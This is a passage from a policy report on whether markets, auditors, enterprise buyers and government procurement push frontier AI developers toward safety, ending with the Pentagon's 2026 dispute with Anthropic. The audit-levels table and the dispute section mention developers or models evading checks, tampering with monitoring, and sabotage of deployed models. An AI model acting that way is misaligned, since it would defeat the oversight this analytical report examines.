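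It is unclear whether a low grade harms a company's business, and the index cannot show this because none of its indicators covers sales, funding or insurance terms. The companies do not seem to fear a bad grade much. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported.

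Anthropic received the highest grade in the index but also suffered the clearest commercial consequence the index describes. It lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the reverse of how market discipline is supposed to work, because a customer penalised the company for keeping a limit.

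Buyers would also struggle to turn these grades into a purchasing rule. A company that insisted on at least a B would have no supplier among the nine, and one that accepted a C would have three. A buyer could still use the ranking to choose between suppliers, but it would be rewarding the best of a group that the experts consider inadequate.

### Good procedures and unsafe models

A company's certificate or grade may reveal little about the particular model a customer wants to buy. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how individual models perform in use. In the same month as the index, the research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up. Those on Google's and xAI's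 models both failed at low cost, although the index had graded the two developers differently, with a C for Google DeepMind and an F for xAI.

A customer who saw only Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could easily miss that it may not cover the model that failed. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that another group found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Tests like these give buyers better information about a model's behaviour than a certificate for procedures, but they don't show how the company would handle its next model.

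Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means checking one part of a company and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

- An auditor checks the main public product, while the company also runs a riskier internal version or one with fewer safeguards for a particular customer.
- The company changes the software around the model after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model access to a new tool.
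- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps.
- The public service is secure, but the company stores the model's weights less carefully. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards.

The same problem limits AIUC-1 and FAR.AI's tests, because good results for one product don't show that the company is careful elsewhere. An outsider who wants to know how a model behaves and how the company is run needs someone to examine both together.

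### The frontier auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by outsiders who have deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

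The auditors would look at a company's models, the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Records of computing use could reveal that a company had trained or run a powerful model without announcing it. Interviews and internal records would help auditors judge whether staff follow the written policies. The proposal is mainly for models whose weights the developer keeps private, and only part of it applies to open-weight models.

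Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the two highest levels assume large investments that had not yet begun.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Hidden systems, deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice | Already |
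| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, computing records, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, safety-related internal messages, and any process the auditors choose to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
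| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and buildings, including unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, an auditor might report that a three-week audit found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor might repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that the developer followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first level 1 audits.

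The levels measure how much confidence the auditor has in a finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a rule such as "no audit, no contract" would also have to specify what the auditor must have found.

Timeliness is harder to achieve than it was in banking, because parts of an AI audit could become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, and a change in those conditions would automatically downgrade the certificate.

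Customers would normally see only a summary with the scope, the level and the conclusions. The board would receive the full report, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. This is more than outsiders get from most current evaluations, which developers and evaluators arrange under confidential contracts. But few people are available to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues also know of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

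### How an audit could win customers

An audit can be profitable for a careful developer when customers cannot otherwise tell careful developers from careless ones. Without the audit, the careful developer pays for safety work and gets no reward. Suppose customers would pay 110 for a careful developer's model and 90 for a careless one's, and being careful costs the developer 15. If customers can't tell which is which and think each equally likely, they will pay 100 for either. The careful developer keeps 85 and the careless one keeps 100. An audit that costs 2 would let the careful developer charge 110 and keep 93, while its rival could charge only 90.

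Brundage and colleagues expect governments and regulated industries to be the most interested in audited models. A company that relied on a credible audit could cite the audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, giving those businesses a reason to ask developers for an audit.

This works only if customers value the safety enough to pay for it. In the example, if they would pay only 5 more for the careful model, the careless developer would earn more even with perfect information. That is plausible where most of the harm would fall on other people. Brundage and colleagues accept that markets may not be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing products, and others may see an advantage in cutting corners. They also recommend audit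 requirements in government purchasing and discuss making audits compulsory.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain from wider auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. This is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts of demand, though it doesn't make their account of the gaps wrong.

### When developers choose and pay the auditor

An auditor that a developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because the developer may not hire it again after a harsh report. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could shop for the agency most willing to give them a good rating, so competition between agencies pushed standards down. Weil expects AI developers to shop for lenient private verifiers in the same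 way.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their annual fees. A firm that audited six developers for equal fees, and had no other business, would get about 17 percent from each. An auditor that refused developers' money would still need their goodwill to get access to their next models.

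One reply is that audits from a firm known for leniency would be worthless. Weil agrees that reputation gives auditors some reason to be rigorous, but he thinks pressure from developers would usually be stronger. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard support him, since the audit firms involved were established and had strong reputations to lose. Another reply is that the state could license auditors and punish lenient ones. Weil objects that this requires a public body with enough expertise to check the auditors' work, and a shortage of such expertise was a main reason for using private auditors.

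Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil gives two reasons why UL differs from an AI auditor. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money if it misjudged an electrical product. Also, the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might injure, so they want strict tests. A frontier model could be used against people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to care how strict the auditor was.

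Weil would make insurers responsible for the checks because they would have to pay claims if they underestimated a risk. AIUC makes a similar argument for its own certificates, saying that it has money at stake if a certified agent causes a loss. The strength of that incentive depends on the share of the losses AIUC has to bear, and the incentive doesn't apply to harms the policy excludes. Weil acknowledges that in a catastrophe too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

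Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from developers paying for their own audits through disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and an independent body to inspect the auditors. They also discuss funding audits through insurers, customers or an industry-wide levy. They do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026, before the industry became used to developers paying.

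Developers are about to hire auditors on a larger scale. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Because it came from talks with the government, it is weak evidence that customers or investors were demanding audits. Two of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would also rely on independent verifiers, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

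## Enterprise customers

Business customers could withhold a lot of money from a frontier developer. By August 2026 they supplied more than 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and over 1,000 business customers were each spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic, according to AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026). A company spending that much usually involves its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department before it signs. Any of them could ask about safety standards, and the developer has a reason to answer well because it could still lose the sale.

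### How a company buys a model

The buyer's security team typically begins with a questionnaire about where the developer stores data, who can see it, and whether the developer will train new models on it. A checklist for AI purchases from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) includes the supplier's finances, the origin of its training data and its data retention. Problems in any of these areas can hurt the buyer directly. For example, a supplier that goes bankrupt leaves its customers without a product. A company that wants to summarise invoices cares much less about whether the developer tests if its models could help someone make biological weapons.

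An enterprise buyer may ask for certificates so that it doesn't have to check everything itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only procedures, and a system card would give the buyer more information about the model. But according to an account of a procurement workshop published by Wired-Gov, buyers rarely ask for model cards, which are similar to system cards. Most purchasing staff don't know how to interpret them, and buyers lack the leverage or technical knowledge to demand better disclosure. For similar reasons, lenders did not read the IMF's reports on financial standards.

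An audit right in the contract lets the customer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the supplier's records. A liability cap limits what the supplier must pay if something goes wrong, and an indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, such as the cost of a copyright claim. Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $2 million a year under a contract that caps liability at one year's fees. If bad advice from the model costs the group $10 million, the developer pays $2 million and the group bears the other $8 million. The developer therefore has much less reason than the group to care about this kind of accident, unless it fears losing the customer.

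Tomei and colleagues note that AI providers have offered some buyers unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, so developers do respond when customers worry about legal risk. But an indemnity covers only the losses it names, and a customer that expects full compensation has less reason to ask how the developer tested the model. The workshop account on Wired-Gov describes liability for AI as still almost entirely unresolved.

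A customer's last chance to apply pressure is at renewal, when it can renegotiate or leave. But suppliers regularly switch on AI features in software already under contract, sometimes without telling the customer, so nobody sends a questionnaire or negotiates terms for those features.

Purchasing departments have limited time and tend to spend it on legal duties and cyberattacks. In a 2026 survey by KPMG, 48 percent of organisations named regulatory compliance as a top driver of how they manage supplier risk, and 37 percent named cyber risk. A voluntary safety standard fits neither category well. Buyers may consider it if a regulator treats it as evidence of compliance, but part of the pressure would then come from the law.

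### Microsoft's rules for its suppliers

A large company can turn its preferences into rules for thousands of suppliers. Tomei and colleagues cite Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules affect suppliers' labour conditions, environmental record and product quality. Microsoft already does something similar for AI.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires all suppliers of AI systems to declare each year that they comply with the company's Data Protection Requirements. They must also provide independent assurance on Section K, the part about AI, by either paying for an outside assessment or submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The rule applies to "publishers", who develop or control an AI system, and to "deployers", who run or integrate one. Microsoft lists large language models and general-purpose models among the systems a publisher might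 supply, so the rule as written covers frontier developers that sell to Microsoft.

Microsoft gives each supplier a green or red status, and its purchasing software checks that status before an order goes ahead. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline for its declaration turns red, and the team running the programme cannot extend the deadline. New suppliers can't start work until they comply, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. This is close to a pure "no certificate, no contract" rule, so a manager who badly wants a product cannot overlook a missing certificate the way a bank might if it feared losing a borrower.

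Microsoft's supplier rule is weaker as a test of safety. The company's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists thirteen requirements in Section K, on matters such as contract terms, incident reporting, risk assessment and monitoring. None of the thirteen headings mentions the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. Assessors check only whether the supplier's own answers are accurate, and only for its work for Microsoft.

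Microsoft has also changed its AI requirements for suppliers. It first added AI rules in version 10 of its supplier requirements, which Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024) described as arguably the largest update since 2018. Lippert explains that at that stage Microsoft would require ISO/IEC 42001 certification from suppliers with sensitive uses of AI, such as those with legal or psychological effects on people. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that version 12 extended independent assurance to both publishers and deployers, and banned suppliers from using prohibited AI practices in their work for Microsoft.

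But version 12 also dropped a requirement that suppliers red-team their AI systems (have testers attack them to find weaknesses) and fix any weaknesses found before deployment. Microsoft now requires proof from more suppliers but no longer explicitly requires the test that would reveal the most about how a system behaves. One possible reason is that a purchasing department may lack the expertise to judge a red-team report.

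The rule probably requires little change from the leading developers, since some of them already hold the certificate. Smaller suppliers may have to change more, and they are less likely to survive without Microsoft's business. Microsoft would also find it awkward to block OpenAI, in which it has invested and whose models it sells.

### What buyers say they want

Surveys of business buyers mostly show performance ahead of security, and they cover very little about safety for anyone else. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, has asked companies why they change models. In its 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), security and safety came first by a small margin. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. This time performance was well ahead, according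 to heise's *Changing of the guard*.

Two other polls covered how buyers choose a supplier. Gartner told respondents to leave cost aside in its small online poll, *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*. Futurum ranked the criteria that organisations use, and privacy placed much higher than in Gartner's poll.

| Survey | What it asked | Performance or expertise | Price | Security, safety or privacy |
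|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures 2024, in Willison | Reasons for moving to a new model | 42% | 44% | 46% |
| Menlo Ventures 2025, in heise | Reasons for changing provider | 61% | 36% | 22% |
| Gartner, 70 people | Top priority apart from cost | 36% | Not an option | 23% |
| Futurum | Criteria for choosing a supplier | Ranked first | 45% | 51% |

The fall from 46 to 22 percent between the two Menlo surveys may be partly due to a change in wording. The category changed from "security and safety" in 2024 to security and compliance in 2025. A buyer worried that a chatbot might insult customers could have chosen the first but not the second.

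The more important problem is that respondents may not have AI safety in mind when they choose security. Futurum's category is data handling and privacy controls, and Gartner's is data privacy and security features. A company could rank these first because it fears leaking customer records, without caring whether the developer has a plan for dangerous capabilities. None of the options in Gartner's poll concerned harm to people outside the buyer's business. Even the most favourable numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence that buyers would penalise a developer for ignoring a frontier safety standard.

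Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies. Anthropic had gained more ground than any other frontier developer since May 2025, and 44 percent of the companies were using its models in production. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to Anthropic's most advanced models, and executives cited rapid improvements in capability as a reason for using Anthropic for software development and data analysis. The gains are therefore weak evidence that customers reward Anthropic's reputation for caution. The sample was not random, and the investment firm that published the survey owns part of OpenAI.

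Buyers have also become more comfortable with the developers. About 80 percent of the companies surveyed were willing to use models hosted directly by the developer, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. The survey doesn't show whether they had done any new safety checks.

### Whether customers can leave

A customer who dislikes a developer's safety record can switch only if it has an alternative, and most large companies seem to have one already. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. In a poll of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, a software company, 81 percent expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026.

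Complete departures are much rarer. According to heise, only 11 percent of respondents in Menlo's 2025 survey had changed provider in the past year. About two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 percent had changed nothing. A company with three suppliers may still shift work between them, which would not count as leaving. This could be a real penalty for the developer that loses work, but the developer would see only lower usage and would have to guess whether the cause was safety, price or a rival's better model.

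Accounts differ on how hard it is to switch models. Clark argues in *The End of LLM Loyalty* that standard interfaces and software for directing work between models have made switching cheaper, while Wang and colleagues found that switching costs were rising. They may be describing different kinds of tasks. A company can move a simple task such as translating emails quite easily, but replacing an agent that staff have connected to the company's accounts and customer records means testing everything again. In the Dataiku poll, 40 percent of the officers said that lock-in or changes in model prices were having a major or devastating effect on their AI budgets.

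Buyers want alternative suppliers mostly for commercial reasons. Constellation Research's *Here’s what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* describes executives in the first half of 2026 as shocked by their bills and anxious to avoid committing to the wrong supplier. Those alternatives would also let them drop a developer with poor safety practices, if they wanted to.

Losing a cautious customer may also do a developer little harm while demand is growing so fast. Business spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025).

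### What safety is worth to a business customer

Customers push for safety when its absence would hurt them. Tomei and colleagues describe how Zoom came under scrutiny for weak encryption when its use surged during the COVID-19 pandemic. Zoom's users had good reason to care because the weakness had exposed their calls. The company hired two outside security firms to test its systems and introduced end-to-end encryption.

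Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model of how such concerns reach an AI developer. One provider sells access to its model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The companies act in this order:

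1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

A firm's cost of producing one unit is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, which combines the provider's data, which help every firm, with the firm's own data, which are more relevant to its business. The number a is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, b is the extra cost with very little safety training, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data are added. If a is 0.40, b is 0.10 and β is 0.5, the unit cost is 0.50 when n is 1. Quadrupling n halves the accident cost, which lowers the unit cost to 0.45.

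Tsoy measures the similarity of firms' products with a number called substitutability, which approaches 0 for unrelated products and 1 for identical ones. For two identical firms whose products have a substitutability of 0.5, his formula for each firm's output simplifies to q = (1 − c)/2.5, and profit is proportional to q².

| | Before | After better safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost, c | 0.50 | 0.45 |
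| Output, q | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| q² | 0.0400 | 0.0484 |

Profit before access fees and the cost of the safety work rises by 21 percent, so a firm that earned $10 million would earn $12.1 million. A customer would pay more for the safer model to get the extra $2.1 million.

A safety improvement that doesn't lower c doesn't raise these firms' profit, so they have no commercial reason to pay for it. For example, if the provider makes its model less useful to criminals who attack hospitals, and neither firm has anything to do with hospitals, their unit cost stays at 0.50 and their profit stays the same, even if the improvement protects many patients.

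#### Why competing firms invest more

If only one of the two firms gets the lower cost, its profit rises by about 28 percent and its rival's falls by about 7 percent. Part of the gain is business taken from the rival, which adds nothing to their combined profit, but each firm still counts it when deciding how much to spend on safety. Tsoy shows that competition therefore generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

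They may still invest too little for society. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that would maximise market welfare, which adds consumers' benefits to profits. By his formulas, the two firms in the example would collect about a fifth more safety data than would maximise the industry's profits, but about a sixth less than would maximise market welfare. With products this similar, investment would exceed the welfare-maximising level only if at least eight firms competed. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although Tsoy adds it in an extension.

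Adding more competitors among an AI provider's business customers doesn't always improve safety. Each firm earns less profit and so invests less of its own money in safety, but the provider may invest more because each improvement serves more customers.

#### Why the provider may invest too little

An AI provider pays for its safety work before it negotiates fees with customers. Suppose an improvement costs $3 million and raises the profits of two customers by $2.1 million each. The improvement is worth making because the total gain is $4.2 million. But if the provider gets half of the gain in each negotiation, it recovers only $2.1 million and loses money. The customers could jointly pay another $1 million, which would cover the provider's cost and still leave them better off, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the other pay.

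Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider, partly through a tax on the companies that benefit. Large customers might also agree to fund or demand an improvement together. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each unit of text processed, because per-unit charges discourage firms from using the AI.

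In an extension with several providers, Tsoy finds that customers' threat to leave for a rival lowers the access fee but leaves safety investment unchanged. This would weaken the case for market discipline, because competition would get customers a discount instead of a safer model. However, he only sketches the extension, and it assumes that something makes switching difficult.

#### What the model leaves out

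Tsoy assumes that only the downstream firms bear the losses from accidents. The provider faces no lawsuits or reputational damage, and it cares about safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee. This assumption is too simple for a company as famous as OpenAI, which is named in headlines when its models cause harm.

He relaxes the assumption in another extension, which bears on the indemnities that providers offer. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing accident costs to the provider, neither safety investment nor profits change, because the provider charges a higher fee. An indemnity could similarly change the price of a model more than its safety. This result depends on the provider and each firm bargaining over the firm's safety work as well as the fee, which they may not do in practice. By contrast, making the provider pay for harm that previously cost neither side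 anything can increase investment, provided that safety work can prevent much of the harm.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. His cost formula suits frequent, smaller errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer as developers add training data. Developers have no comparable record for estimating how much a given amount of work reduces the chance of a disaster. The model may therefore explain why chatbots give better refund advice, but it offers little reason to expect customers to enforce the frontier safety standards.

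### When a weak safety requirement backfires

In Tsoy's model, requiring downstream firms to meet a minimum level of safety never reduces total investment in safety, unless the requirement is so strict that firms give up on AI. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion. They study a provider that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on the finished product's safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

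Suppose the provider and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 of safety and the product reaches 0.50. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, which it already does, the provider can stop investing because the specialist will do all the work itself. The specialist's share of the revenue (0.245) is slightly more than the cost of reaching 0.49 (0.240).

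| | No requirement | 0.49 for the specialist | 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the provider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Provider's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

The drop in safety is tiny here, but the specialist loses nearly all its profit to the provider. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak requirement has this effect. The last column shows that requirements on both companies can double the product's safety and leave both better off. A promise alone would not achieve this, because once the provider has done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised.

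Tsoy says the two models differ because Laufer and colleagues use simplified costs and don't model downstream competition and bargaining directly. Neither paper tests its theoretical results on real contracts. The risk of backfiring seems most serious where a provider can easily leave safety work to its customers. For example, a specialist can add a filter for bad medical advice, but it can't protect the provider's model weights from theft.

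Both papers are about regulators, but a customer's purchasing rule could have a similar effect. If a hospital demands a certificate only from the company that sells it a medical chatbot, the developer of the underlying model may leave the safety work to that company. Microsoft reduces this danger by covering both publishers and deployers when both sell to it. A developer whose model reaches Microsoft only inside another supplier's product has no contract with Microsoft to lose.

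## Governments as customers

A company buying AI software has little commercial reason to pay for safeguards that protect only other people. A government may have a reason to, because many of those people are its citizens. It can require a developer to protect model weights from theft, or to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, even if the office buying the software would never notice the difference.

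Government terms also spread easily. The General Services Administration negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, so one of its clauses can end up in contracts across the government. A contractor that builds its product on another company's model then needs that company to agree to terms that let it comply. Cities and smaller countries can copy the wording instead of hiring specialists to write their own.

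A government can also shut a developer out of other companies' products. Two American statutes let officials exclude a supplier they consider a supply-chain risk, even as a subcontractor. But a government is less free than a company to choose its reasons for refusing a supplier. A bank's directors may drop a supplier because they dislike its chief executive's opinions, while the First Amendment generally forbids the US government to punish a contractor for its speech.

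### What the purchasing rules cover

Most government purchasing rules for AI deal with data, political neutrality or how officials use a system. They contain much less about how a developer should run its company.

| Buyer | Rule | Main subject | What it requires on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | White House budget office guidance, April 2025 | Data rights, avoiding dependence on one supplier, preference for American AI | Agencies test high-impact uses and keep people in charge of them |
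| US federal agencies | White House budget office guidance, December 2025 | Truthful and politically neutral language models | Agencies collect documents such as system cards |
| US Department of War | Secretary's memorandum, January 2026 | "Any lawful use" of the AI it buys | Nothing in the clause itself |
| Agencies buying through GSA | Contract clause, October 2026 | Government data in language models | Mainly data security |
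| California | Governor's order of 2023 and guidelines of 2024 | Disclosure of generative AI in products | Agencies assess risks, drawing on a voluntary federal framework |
| European Union | Optional model clauses, updated in 2025 | Public purchases of high-risk AI | Suppliers meet terms based on the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Procurement Act 2023 and government guidance | Fair competition, exclusion of unsuitable suppliers, openness about AI use | Guidance for officials on managing risks |

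None of these rules appears to make a contract depend on the Seoul commitments, a Hiroshima report or an outside audit of the developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require such audits, especially in health and defence. California comes closest to using a voluntary standard. The governor's 2023 order told officials to build on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute. But a state agency can apply that framework to its own use of a chatbot without learning how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities. In March 2026 the governor also ordered officials to draft certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

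The European model clauses cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A city buying software that decides who receives a benefit could use them to hold the supplier to the AI Act's requirements, so the clauses mostly write existing law into a contract. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the AI Act excludes defence entirely, so the clauses would not help with a military purchase. British law lets public bodies exclude suppliers for serious misconduct, poor performance on earlier contracts or threats to national security. An official could try to fit a developer's broken safety promise into one of those grounds, but none explicitly covers it.

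GSA's clause shows how the wording of a purchasing rule can work against safety measures. The first draft, published on 6 March 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It also provided, with some qualification, that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Voluntary safeguards are discretionary by definition, so a filter against instructions for making a pathogen could have fallen under the ban if no law required it.

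GSA revised the draft in June and gave it a new title that referred to safeguarding data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several concessions to suppliers, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to correct a breach before GSA ends the contract. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). According to Robles (2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), GSA made further changes that industry groups had requested and set 19 October as the starting date. Suppliers therefore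 had a good deal of influence over the terms meant to discipline them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest use of government purchasing power against a frontier developer came in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic remove two limits on the use of its model, Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

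American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

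In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

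The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some six months to make the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Under that order, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude for its payroll. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

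Several agencies acted within hours of the president's announcement. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude. They were following the president's instruction, and Judge Lin's order does not record any agency concluding that Claude was unsafe for the agency's own work.

#### The reasons on each side

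The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that commanders could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would have good reason to object to making such a call in the middle of an operation.

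Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a conflict. In court, the government later dropped the claim about live access and argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with a future version before delivering it. The government said it could no longer trust the company, partly because of its statements to the press.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control. On surveillance, the company argued that AI could combine information about Americans on a scale existing law did not anticipate. It denied wanting a veto over particular operations and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

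Anthropic had a stronger case on the risk of sabotage. It gave unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. But even without fearing sabotage, the Pentagon could still have wanted a supplier that set fewer conditions.

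#### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes with different routes to court, so Anthropic filed two challenges, both on 9 March 2026. Officials had rarely used these powers before, and Lawfare, a legal publication, knew of only one earlier case, from September 2025.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the exclusion | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
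| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
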